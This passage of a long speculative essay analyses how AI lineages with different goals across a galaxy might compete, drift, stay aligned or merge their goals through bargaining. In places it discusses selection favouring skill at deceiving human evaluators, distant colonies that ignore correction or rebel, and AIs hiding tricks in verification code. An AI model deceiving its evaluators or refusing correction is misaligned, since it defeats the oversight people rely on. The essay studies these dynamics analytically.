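This theorem concerns fitness, and Harris notes that the distribution of programs need not converge. Suppose one locked program makes paperclips, another makes happiness, and both have fitness 2, so they double every generation. If they start with 30% and 70% of the population, they keep those shares forever.

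The mix of programs may not even stabilise. In one of Harris's examples, a chain of new designs has fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each design also leaves locked copies, which never change. Mean fitness approaches 1, but no design reaches it, so slightly fitter designs keep displacing the older locked copies. If the first 10 designs aim for paperclips, the next 90 for happiness, the next 900 for paperclips, and so on, the majority goal would keep switching forever, even though nearly every program at any moment would be a locked copy.

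Harris also considers a case where fitness is the sum of two independent parts, real capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators. Under the same conditions, selection pushes both parts to their maximum. If a goal contributed to fitness in this way, selection would favour it too, but the model gives no reason to expect convergence on a goal that contributes nothing.

Several of the model's simplifications matter for a galaxy of AIs. Its programs can't communicate, form alliances, respond to one another's strategies or combine their code. Humans also decide how many resources each program gets. If AIs competed for stars instead, fitness would depend on their opponents. Lineage A might defeat B, B defeat C and C defeat A, so no lineage would be the fittest. The theorem also requires a limit on fitness, which seems plausible once AIs have found the best technology that physics allows.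 Without a limit, a large fraction of programs could have zero fitness at any given time.

### When every goal recommends the same strategy

The happiness lineage fell behind because it spent resources on happiness before launching its probes. It could instead have copied its rival by settling as many stars as possible first and creating happiness later. A lineage that wanted paperclips or digits of pi could do the same. If they all used this strategy equally well, their goals would have no effect on their growth, and the covariance in the Price equation would be zero.

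The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar idea, the strategy-stealing assumption, about competition between humans and AIs with other goals. It holds that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. If the assumption also applies to lineages, a lineage with a tenth of the galaxy's resources should be able to keep about a tenth of the influence over the long-run future, whatever its goals.

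The assumption fails for some goals. A lineage that wants happiness as soon as possible can't postpone it. One that refuses to dismantle inhabited planets will get less material than one that is willing to. A lineage that wants a single perfect garden may stop expanding after one star, although it might still seek more territory to defend the garden. A lineage that hates suffering may give in to an enemy that threatens to cause it.

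Selection would probably remove goals that are urgent, easily satisfied or restrictive, but many others would do equally well. Even a tiny difference in growth rate matters over enough time. Suppose storing and protecting a goal of happiness slows a lineage's growth by one part in a million per generation. Relative to a pure replicator's, its population would fall by 63% after a million generations and by a factor of nearly 500 million after 20 million generations, or 20 billion years if each generation takes 1,000 years. But a pure replicator has to store a goal too, and "make copies of this lineage" may not take less memory than "make paperclips".

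### Convergence by chance

Chance alone can eliminate goals that are equally fit. Suppose a galaxy has room for *N* AIs. In each generation, every place goes to an exact copy of an AI picked at random from the previous generation. Some AIs will leave several copies and others none, so some goals will disappear.

To see how long this takes, trace the AIs' ancestry backwards. Any two AIs have a 1/*N* chance of being copies of the same parent. If the population descends from *k* ancestors at some point, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs of them, so the average wait until two share a parent is about 2*N*/(*k*(*k* − 1)) generations. The total wait until only one ancestor is left is

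2*N* × [1/(2 × 1) + 1/(3 × 2) + … + 1/(*N*(*N* − 1))] = 2*N*(1 − 1/*N*)

The sum simplifies because 1/(*k*(*k* − 1)) equals 1/(*k* − 1) − 1/*k*, so the middle terms cancel. After about 2*N* generations, every AI therefore has the goal of a single ancestor.

How long this takes depends on how many units compete and how often they are replaced. A unit might be the AI at one star, or a bloc of stars that wins or loses territory together.

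| Competing units | Length of a generation | Average time until one goal is left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion stars | 1,000 years | 200 trillion years |
| 1 million blocs | 10,000 years | 20 billion years |
| 1,000 blocs | 1 million years | 2 billion years |

The first of these times is more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. The calculation also assumes that any unit can replace any other, however far apart they are.

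This is convergence in the full sense if the goals are agent-neutral, but chance determines which goal wins. Each goal's probability of taking over equals its starting share. If AIs whose goal is to make paperclips start with 10% of the galaxy, they have a 10% chance of ending up with all of it. Two galaxies that start with the same mix of goals could each converge on a different one.

The result also depends on exact copying. If a fraction *μ* of copies acquire a completely new goal, the chance that two AIs picked at random share a goal settles at about 1/(1 + 2*Nμ*). With *N* = 1,000 blocs, this chance is 33% if one copy in a thousand changes its goal and 99.8% if one in a million does. So when lineages keep replacing one another, accurate copying helps make the galaxy uniform.

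Selection stops if every AI can hold its star forever, because no AI then takes another's place and each lineage's share stays the same. It also stops for as long as defences or a common government protect every lineage, including any that would lose in open competition.

### Selection for patience

Selection would most clearly favour patience. Suppose a lineage's resources grow by 2% per century if it reinvests everything, and by 1% if it spends half its gains on what it wants. After 100,000 years, a lineage that reinvested everything would have about 19,000 times as much as one that started equally rich but spent half its gains. As long as growth continues, AIs that care about the distant future as much as the present should come to own nearly everything.

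Hanson's model of colonisation has a similar result. Once the colonisation wave moves at a steady speed, colonists will accept any delay in the return on an investment, provided the return arrives far enough out to keep up with the wave. They discount returns that fall behind it, so they still hurry to reach the next star.

Patience determines when an AI wants to use its resources but not what it wants to use them for. Patient AIs that wanted to make paperclips, calculate pi or cause suffering would all reinvest everything for the first billion years. Selection for patience even weakens later selection among goals, because the remaining AIs behave the same way despite having different goals.

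Differences in terminal goals matter again when growth ends. A lineage that wants paperclips must eventually stop reinvesting and make them, presumably when it has no more stars to settle and no better technology to find. It would then divert resources from defence to paperclips, while a lineage that only wanted to multiply could put everything into conquest. Selection for replication would begin again if attackers could take territory from defenders. But if defenders could hold their territory with few resources, patient lineages could use the rest for their different goals.

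### Do shares of influence stay constant?

Tomasik discusses a 2014 argument by Christiano that the distribution of values might change less once machines do most of the work. Today, much of the world's new wealth goes to workers, whose values the owners of capital don't control. Children and employees also adopt only some of the values of their parents and bosses. Machines might adopt their owners' values much more faithfully, and more income would come from investment. Someone who owned 1% of the world's wealth could then keep that share as the total grew. Christiano thought this was possible but not especially likely.

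Tomasik replies that investors make different bets, some on the next Google and others on the next Pets.com, an online shop that failed. Christiano accepts this and says that the argument shows only that shares stay constant in expectation.

A goal's expected share can stay constant even if one goal eventually replaces all the others. In the random-copying model, a goal with 10% of the galaxy has an expected share of 10% at every later date, but eventually that is the average of a 10% chance of having everything and a 90% chance of having nothing. For actual shares to stay constant, lineages would have to pool their risks, for example by each owning a fixed percentage of every star's output. Tomasik makes a similar point about investors who buy the whole market, and doubts that everyone would do so.

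Tomasik also argues that many changes in power are not random. Wars destroy some countries and spare others, and people in the same country tend to share values. Weaker powers may unite against the strongest one, which makes its share more likely to fall than to rise. If lineages always united against any lineage that was close to controlling half the galaxy, no goal could take over. But weaker powers sometimes join the strongest one instead, which would speed up convergence.

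Even a lineage that protected its goals perfectly would face these changes. In a 2018 essay that Tomasik quotes, Hanson imagines AIs whose values are stored in small, separate modules with redundant copies. These AIs might have much less internal drift, where an agent's own values change, and much less cultural drift. But Hanson expects their values to drift anyway through competition and "influence drift", where some agents gain power and others lose it.

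Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, describes two ways values might stop changing. A power with stable values could take over and suppress all others, or decentralised competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. Immortality guarantees neither outcome, since cities and firms can outlive their members and still change their values, and old software works less well as everything around it changes. Hanson thinks competition may produce convergence in the long run, but guesses that convergence would happen much faster under central organisations strong enough to regulate competition. He also expects Earth's civilisation to face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, even if a single power still rules it then.

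## Can a galaxy-wide civilisation keep its parts aligned?

A single power can restrain competition only if it can see what is happening and respond, and both take a long time across a galaxy. Light needs about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would experience that as 100 billion years. For such an AI, a message to the nearest star would take about 4 million subjective years, and even a light-speed message through the Earth would take twelve subjective hours. The branches of a lineage would therefore do nearly all their thinking without hearing from one another.

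In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Ćirković considers delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial, and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires. This is reasonable for minds that run at human speed, but an hour's delay would last 114 subjective years for an AI that runs a million times faster.

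An AI could make the wait feel shorter by thinking more slowly. To a mind a thousand times slower than ours, a signal's trip across the galaxy would feel like a century. An AI might also slow down so that it can compute more in total. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) explains that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore wait until the universe is much colder, and then compute very slowly. But a lineage that slowed down while its rivals were still claiming stars might lose those stars to them.

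### When distance becomes permanent

Gravity will keep the Milky Way together with only the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group. Communication with galaxies outside the group will be delayed at first and then impossible, once the isolation described earlier begins about 150 billion years from now. Ord estimates that nearby groups could exchange hundreds of questions and answers before they lose contact.

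Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a colony and its home can exchange. Light that sets out today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.6 billion light years away. Call this distance *R*ₘₐₓ and treat it as a budget. A ship that travels at a fraction *v* of light speed to a galaxy now at distance *R* uses up *R*/*v* of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each one-way message after the ship arrives uses up another *R*. If there is time for *n* messages, then

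*R*/*v* + *nR* = *R*ₘₐₓ, so *n* = *R*ₘₐₓ/*R* − 1/*v*

For NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light years away and just outside the Local Group, *n* is about 2,770. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, *n* is about 70.

If a civilisation settles every galaxy it can reach, the fraction of those galaxies that can exchange at least *n* messages with home is 1/(1 + *vn*)³, where *v* is the settlers' travel speed as a fraction of the speed of light.

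| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Can send a message home | Can also get a reply | Can exchange ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 58% | 12.5% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Nearly 100% | 12.5% | 4% | 0.08% |

If probes travelled at 26% of light speed, half the colonies could never get a message back to the home civilisation. The home civilisation could still reach them with messages sent early enough, for example while their probes were in flight, but it would never learn how the colonies had interpreted them. Any agreement with these colonies has to be built into their probes before departure or depend on one-way updates.

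These limits assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord notes that they might not hold if the dark energy behind the acceleration behaves differently than the standard cosmological model predicts.

The limits also affect which goals would spread. A lineage that cares only about its home planet might gather resources from other galaxies to protect it, but Olson points out that it would gain nothing from colonies too far away to send anything back. A lineage that wants happiness everywhere has reason to found them anyway. Expansion can also continue without any shared goal, since each colony needs only its own reason to settle the next galaxy.

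### One interpreter or many copies

Suppose a lineage that wants to create happiness has spread across the Milky Way, and one colony discovers a new kind of creature. The colony has to decide whether the creature's feelings count as happiness. Forethought describes two ways an institution can handle such questions. It can keep one central interpreter of its goal and build its other AIs to do what the interpreter wants, or it can give every site its own full understanding of the goal.

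Forethought thinks an institution with a complex goal would prefer the central design as far as communication allows. The institution could then devote a lot of resources to interpreting the goal correctly. If a question had no clear answer, the interpreter could pick one for everyone, whereas separate copies might pick different answers and come into conflict. An AI built to follow the interpreter would also have reason to ask it when unsure.

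But a colony 50,000 light years from the centre would wait 100,000 years for an answer. If it did nothing in the meantime, a rival could take the stars around it. If it acted on its best guess, it would be interpreting the goal for itself, and the design would no longer be centralised in practice.

A full copy at every site avoids the wait but allows sites to reach different answers. It also changes what happens when an interpreter corrupts the goal. Suppose each interpreter has a 1% chance of doing so within a billion years. With one central interpreter, there is a 1% chance that the whole galaxy adopts the corrupted goal, though its parts would still agree with each other. With a million independent sites, about 10,000 will probably corrupt the goal, each in its own way, and so disagree with one another and with the 990,000 or so that keep the original.

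### What messages can and cannot correct

Colonies that still want to agree can resolve their differences by exchanging messages. Forethought suggests that they carry perfectly preserved rules for settling any differences they find when they meet. For example, the rule might be to wake a stored copy of the original mind, show it both colonies' interpretations and adopt its verdict. Colonies 10 light years apart could compare answers every decade, so they would have little time to diverge, but colonies on opposite sides of the galaxy would only have information about each other that was 100,000 years old.

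Colonies that check their goals only against their neighbours' can still end up with very different goals. If each colony tolerates a difference of 0.1 percentage points between the weight it gives to happiness and the weight its neighbour gives, a line of about 1,000 colonies could run from 0% to 100% without any two neighbours objecting. Colonies can avoid this by also comparing themselves with the stored original.

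A colony that no longer wants correction can ignore messages, and force would arrive too late. If a colony at one edge of the galaxy rebelled, the news would take 100,000 years to reach the other edge, and a fleet sent back at a tenth of light speed would take another million. In those 1.1 million years, rebels moving at the same speed could travel 110,000 light years, more than the width of the galaxy. Each region would therefore need its own loyal forces, whose loyalty would depend on their copies of the goal.

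Messages can also do harm. Ćirković expects dangerous ideologies to spread between stars as radio signals or self-reproducing software, which take far fewer resources to send than fleets. A colony that accepts corrections from elsewhere might also accept a dangerous ideology, but it can't be corrected if it ignores all messages.

### Three conditions that could stop competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming is a past example. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Assadi says any of three conditions could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination,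 or a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could ban practices that competition would otherwise favour. It might allow only AIs that shared its goal, or let thousands of goals coexist under laws against conquest. Assadi observes that the largest units of organisation have grown over time, from single cells to social animals and from small bands to superpowers, which may suggest that a world government will eventually form. But no state has ruled the whole world, and one that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time available.

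In multilateral coordination, the parties agree to limit what they do but keep their different goals. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Enforcement is much easier among fishers who can see when someone is in the wrong spot than between lineages 1,000 light years apart, which would learn of a violation 1,000 years late.

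Distant lineages could instead build machines to enforce an agreement locally, but each would have to be sure that the others hadn't tampered with the code. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The code had to cheat while looking harmless to expert judges. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a nuclear weapon. Advanced AIs might be much better at finding such tricks, but also better at hiding them.

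A strong defensive advantage also lets many different goals survive. Before long-distance sailing, hunter-gatherers on remote islands could keep their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. A lineage that spends its resources on happiness could keep its stars if nobody can take them. But it would first have to win those stars, and Assadi is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

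If competition decides the future whenever all three conditions are absent, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as their joint absence. For instance, if there is a 60% chance that no world government forms, a 50% chance that coordination also fails in that case, and a 40% chance that defenders have no strong advantage if both are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. Assadi also notes that the same problem arises again whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

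Of the three conditions, only a world government could impose a single goal. Coordination and defence would protect the existing variety from selection.

### A power that nobody can overthrow

Forethought argues that a world government could last if it began as a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic power and the ability to make any number of AIs that reliably share its goal. These AIs could do all the essential work, so nobody else could harm the institution by refusing to cooperate. They could also outnumber everyone else, letting the institution assign one to watch each potential rebel.

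Much less control would probably be enough. Forethought thinks the institution might only have to prevent extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel, since anyone who escaped could build a rival civilisation. Escape would probably no longer be dangerous once the institution's probes held all the resources within reach. Other agents could keep their terminal goals, but the institution's goal would determine what happened to the galaxy.

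Distance weakens this argument because an institution spread across a galaxy can't send help quickly. In practice, it would be many separate institutions with the same goal, each dominant around its own star. Forethought accepts that the most distant colonies couldn't communicate and relies on every expedition having stable values. Keeping the institution united would then depend on accurate copying and safe redesign at each site.

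Hanson has suggested that a civilisation might forbid expansion in order to stay unified. If it remained in one solar system, its parts could consult one another within hours. Ord calculates that delaying expansion by a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and delaying it by 100 million years about 2%. A civilisation could therefore spend a million years working out its goal and testing its probes before launching any.

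A ban on expansion works only if nobody else is expanding. Ćirković points out that a species that stays at home leaves the universe's resources to others, who will spread their own values. Even without aliens, a single unauthorised probe could escape and do the same. A ban could therefore keep one civilisation united without affecting the goals pursued in most of the galaxy.

### If stars are easy to defend

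MacAskill argues in Forethought's 2025 essay that space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent even without a dominant institution. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles one first can keep it indefinitely. Owners might trade stars or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. If stars went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement would get nearly everything, while an auction would favour the richest.

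The period that decides which goals survive could be short. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small craft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. If ten lineages with different goals each claimed stars during that period, all ten goals could survive.

Defenders have had the advantage before, in the age of castles and in the trenches of the First World War, but new weapons ended it. MacAskill thinks the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it once there was nothing important left to invent. Ćirković gives several reasons to expect defenders to have the advantage in wars between stars. They can see more of what is happening, have short supply lines and can concentrate their forces, while attackers have to cross light years of empty space. Defenders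 facing defeat could destroy the resources the attackers came for, and attackers looking for resources could usually find an undefended star instead.

These arguments apply best to attackers who want resources. A lineage that wanted to stop its neighbour from creating suffering might not mind if the neighbour destroyed its own star system.

### Why space limits selection

A lineage can outgrow its rivals only while it has empty stars to settle. The earlier comparison, in which a lineage that spent a tenth of its resources on happiness fell far behind its rival, assumed that every probe found a star. But a lineage that spreads in all directions at speed *v* can settle a volume of at most (4/3)π(*vt*)³ in time *t*. When the time doubles, this limit grows eightfold, however fast the probes copy themselves. In a thin disc like the Milky Way's, it grows closer to fourfold. Most colonies would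 soon have no empty stars nearby, so they would gain nothing by launching extra probes.

A small advantage in speed may also have a limited effect. Suppose two lineages start 50,000 light years apart, one spreading at 10% of light speed and the other at 9%. They meet after about 263,000 years, when the faster lineage has covered 53% of the distance. If stars are easy to defend, the border could stay there. Speed matters much more if both lineages start from the same star, because the faster one reaches every other star first. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) finds that being able to travel faster helps only up to a point if a rival civilisation is already visible when expansion begins.

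Selection for speed is strongest at the frontier, which contains few of the colonies. If a lineage has settled a disc 10,000 light years in radius in hops of 10 light years, only about 0.2% of its stars are within one hop of the edge. Colonies behind the edge can spend their resources on happiness or paperclips without losing a race for new stars.

But the colonies behind the frontier were once on it. If fast colonists won each new star, their goals would spread through the settled region, and the colonists furthest from home would come from lineages that had been through the most rounds of selection. However, if nobody can conquer a settled star, selection for speed stops there once the first colonists arrive. Colonists who had hurried only so that they could make paperclips could then start making them.

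### Would separation lead to war?

The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would make people diverge and then fight. Torres concluded in Nautilus that settlement could make humanity's annihilation more likely. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) inspired Torres's paper, also warned of conflict between separated worlds.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out Torres's reasoning. Hobbes thought that people without a government would fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation. Torres thinks that settlers across space would be in this position for three reasons. They would become different species, with different emotions and ways of understanding the world. The distances between them would make it very hard to maintain common institutions. And new weapons might be too powerful and varied for deterrence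 to work reliably.

Only some of this applies to AIs. Lineages that copied their goals exactly wouldn't evolve apart the way animals on separate islands do. They could still diverge by answering new questions differently, and the distance between them would delay any attempt to settle their disagreements.

Ćirković replies that redesigned minds would become just as diverse if they all stayed on Earth, where their enemies would be much easier to reach. He also argues that history's worst violence came from attempts to impose uniformity, not from diversity. If so, a lineage that tried to force its diverging colonies to conform could cause the kind of war that Torres fears.

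Ćirković also attributes aggression to natural selection and expects minds that no longer evolve this way to be more peaceful. But even an AI without an aggressive temperament could want resources that its neighbour holds, such as iron.

The two also disagree about weapons. Torres imagines ones that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would require about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. This is a good objection to galaxy-destroying weapons, but an attacker could wipe out a single colony with far less energy.

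Philosophical Disquisitions objects that isolation should make war less likely, since colonies that have their own resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about. But this depends on the colonies' goals. An AI that wants to end suffering everywhere can't ignore a colony 200 light years away, though an AI that cares only about its own star could. Torres gives the example of colonies that try to eliminate suffering by killing every creature that can suffer.

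Ćirković defends diversity but expects some goals to disappear. He argues that an AI that wanted to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted paperclips, so spaceship-makers would be far more likely to fill the universe. However, a paperclip-maker that planned ahead would build spaceships first. And if defenders have the overwhelming advantage Ćirković describes, any stars the paperclip-maker already holds should be safe.

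Trade, persuasion and conquest could continue within each galaxy group for trillions of years after the groups lose contact with one another. By about 450 billion years from now, the galaxies of the Local Group will have merged into one. Its inhabitants might eventually share a single goal, but they could not find out whether other groups had settled on the same one.

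## Could AIs with different goals merge them into one?

Lineages that can still reach one another could agree on a single goal that gives some weight to each of theirs, build an AI to pursue it, and give that AI everything they own. In this extreme case of the strategic goal changes discussed earlier, each lineage gives up its goal because it expects the joint AI to serve that goal better than fighting the other lineages would.

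Wei Dai's 2008 mailing-list post *trade or merge?* compares AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because managers and employees have aims of their own. AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. They would have to check its program only once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than checking what program an existing AI runs. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

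The blogger Scott Alexander called such a merger a values handshake. In an essay quoted on LessWrong's *Values handshakes* page, a human-built AI that makes paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that makes thumbtacks. A war would use up resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and might end with the loser destroying everything. If both AIs know that the paperclip maker has a 60% chance of winning, they can skip the war and become one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". Alexander thinks this is better than dividing the universe, because the joint AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits better and face enemies as a single force.

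### Why the joint goal is a weighted sum

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about ethics that also applies to joint AIs. It assumes that each founder ranks risky prospects by their expected utility, and that the joint AI does too. It also assumes a Pareto condition: if all the founders find two prospects equally good, so does the joint AI. The joint utility function must then have the form that Mongin (1994) gives:

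*u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* + *b*

Here *uᵢ* is the utility function of founder *i*, *aᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The weights are all positive if the joint AI also prefers any prospect that is better for one founder and no worse for the others.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with two people dividing fruit, and the same steps work for the two AIs. Each founder's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let *W*(*p*, *t*) be the joint utility when the paperclip maker's utility is *p* and the thumbtack maker's is *t*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0.

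1. Compare two coin tosses. The first gives the founders either *p* and *t* or nothing at all. The second gives either *p* to the paperclip maker alone or *t* to the thumbtack maker alone. Each founder has the same expected utility in both, so the joint AI must be indifferent. Therefore *W*(*p*, *t*) = *W*(*p*, 0) + *W*(0, *t*).
2. The paperclip maker finds an outcome with utility *p* exactly as good as a probability *p* of its best outcome and otherwise its worst. If the thumbtack maker gets nothing either way, the joint AI must agree, so *W*(*p*, 0) = *p* × *W*(1, 0).
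3. By the same reasoning, *W*(0, *t*) = *t* × *W*(0, 1). The joint utility is therefore *p* times one fixed weight plus *t* times another.

Philosophers dispute whether these utility numbers measure anyone's well-being, which affects whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. The founders of a joint AI can ignore this dispute because they only want their preferences satisfied.

But an AI that maximises a weighted sum of two goals doesn't necessarily divide resources according to the weights. Suppose each star can be made into the same number of either paperclips or thumbtacks. An AI that values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4 would make only paperclips. An AI that maximises 0.6 log(paperclips) + 0.4 log(thumbtacks) would split the stars 60–40, but it would refuse some gambles that both founders would take. For example, it would keep 100 stars rather than accept an even chance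 of having 10 or 240, even though the gamble would give each founder 25% more of its product on average. The founders could also draw lots before merging, with a 60% chance that the joint AI will want only paperclips.

### How bargaining sets the weights

The weights, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine, depend on what each founder could get without an agreement, its fallback payoff. Suppose the paperclip maker would win a war with probability 5/7, and the damage would leave the winner able to make 70 trillion of its product. The fallback payoffs are then 50 trillion expected paperclips and 20 trillion expected thumbtacks. Suppose also that some stars suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks, so that at peace the AIs could together make *p* trillion paperclips and *t* trillion thumbtacks for any *p* and *t* with *p*² + *t*² = 100².

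In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. He proved that this is the only rule that never picks an agreement when another would be better for both, treats identical parties alike, picks the same agreement whatever units each side's gains are measured in, and still picks it if the sides lose options they wouldn't have chosen.

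| Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Gains over war | Product of gains | 4 × paperclips + 3 × thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 28 | 46 and 8 | 368 | 468 |
| 80 | 60 | 30 and 40 | 1,200 | 500 |
| 60 | 80 | 10 and 60 | 600 | 480 |

The Nash solution is 80 trillion paperclips and 60 trillion thumbtacks. The joint AI will choose this if the founders give paperclips and thumbtacks weights in the ratio 4 to 3. The stronger founder's goal gets the larger weight, but the weaker founder still gets three times what it could expect from a war.

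If the founders insisted on equal gains instead of Nash's rule, the joint AI would make about 84 trillion paperclips and 54 trillion thumbtacks, which the paperclip maker would prefer. The thumbtack maker could object that this split depends on the units, since counting thumbtacks in pairs would change it.

### Bets that shift the weights

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the founders to agree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that it doesn't extend well to people who disagree about them. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what an efficient agreement looks like in that case, meaning one where no change would help one founder without hurting another.

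In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so they both prefer the bet.

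A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the colour. It would give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above two thirds, give Bob the whole cake if her weight were below one third, and cut the cake in half if her weight were in between. Dai had suggested that a merged AI average its founders' beliefs as well as their goals, but with equal weights such an AI would also cut the cake in half.

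Critch proves that in an efficient agreement, the weight of founder *i* after the joint AI has made observations *o* is proportional to

*wᵢ* × *Pᵢ*(*o*)

where *wᵢ* is the founder's starting weight and *Pᵢ*(*o*) is the probability that its beliefs assigned to those observations, given what the joint AI did. Weight therefore moves towards whoever predicted better. If the founders' beliefs are the same, the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

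The shift can be large. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks each unexplored star has a 60% chance of having iron-rich planets, the thumbtack maker thinks 40%, and they start with equal weights. The joint AI explores 100 stars and finds iron-rich planets at 60 of them. This result was 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely under the paperclip maker's beliefs as under the thumbtack maker's, so the paperclip maker's weight rises from 50% to 99.97%. If they had predicted 51% and 49%, and 51% of the stars had iron-rich planets, a similar shift would take about 10,000 stars. A merged AI that starts with equal weights could therefore end up pursuing almost only one founder's goal, even though both founders agreed to merge because they expected to gain.

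Critch assumes that the founders know each other's beliefs and still disagree. AIs that shared all their data before merging might have few disagreements left to bet on. Critch and Russell (2017) add in *Servant of Many Masters* that the parties must be willing to uphold the agreement after the bets are settled. The loser of a bet would have reason to break a treaty, but after merging it would no longer exist as a separate agent that could break one.

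Critch also suggests that a mind combining several outlooks in this way, and giving more weight to the values that came with better predictions, might feel that it was discovering the answer to a moral question.

### What could stop a merger

Each founder has to trust the joint AI, because if someone has rigged its program, the cheated side might get nothing. In the Nash example, the thumbtack maker compares 60 trillion from an unrigged merger with 20 trillion from war, so it should agree if it thinks the chance that the program is unrigged is more than one third. The paperclip maker compares 80 trillion with 50 trillion, so it needs to be more than 62.5% sure. Checking might be hardest for minds whose goals are spread through the whole system, because they would have no separate utility function to copy into the joint AI.

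Minds that can't build a joint AI could instead each rewrite themselves to pursue the common goal. Dai points out that they might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. The merging might then stop when only two groups were left, since nobody else could do the checking.

A promise can also fail because one side gains by breaking it later. Suppose the AIs draw lots for the whole galaxy instead of fighting, with a 5/7 chance for the paperclip maker. If it loses the draw, it can still start the war and win with probability 5/7. Its total chance of getting the galaxy is then 45/49, or 92%, so the thumbtack maker has good reason to refuse the draw. A merger avoids this problem only if both founders give up their weapons. They could disarm in small steps, so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step, but branches thousands of light years apart would wait a long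 time between steps.

Alexander assumes that the AIs agree on who would win. Suppose instead that each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a war that would leave the winner able to make 90 trillion of its product. Each expects 72 trillion from fighting, but no fixed plan can give both AIs more than about 71 trillion each. They might still avoid war by holding a harmless contest for the whole galaxy. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning that too, it expects 80 trillion. This is the same kind of bet as the one about the cake, and it works only if the loser can't start a real war afterwards.

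With three or more AIs, some might merge against the rest. *Acausal normalcy* notes that a joint utility function for many civilisations has to survive any group that merges to oppose it. Suppose three equally strong AIs plan to share a galaxy, and any two could defeat the third without losing anything. Each could take a third, but two of them could merge and take half each. The excluded AI could then offer one of them 60% to switch sides, and any division would be vulnerable to some offer like this. The first irreversible merger would end the bargaining, so the final goal might depend on which two AIs merged first.

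AIs may not need to merge to save on these costs. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai points out that copies of a single AI could take over much larger parts of an economy than companies own today. This would work even for AIs without explicit utility functions.

### Trade and threats between moral views

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that groups with different values could gain enormously from trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much well-being as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its goal.

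Two groups can also use the same resources to serve both their goals. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings with plenty of both. Suppose a star can support 100 units of bliss, 100 units of wisdom, or 90 units of each in the same minds. The combined plan gives each group 90 units of what it values, while splitting the star in half gives each 50.

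These gains shrink when both groups always want more and each needs resources arranged in a very particular way. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Paperclip makers and thumbtack makers might be in a similar position. If all stars suited both products equally well, the two groups would gain only peace from a deal.

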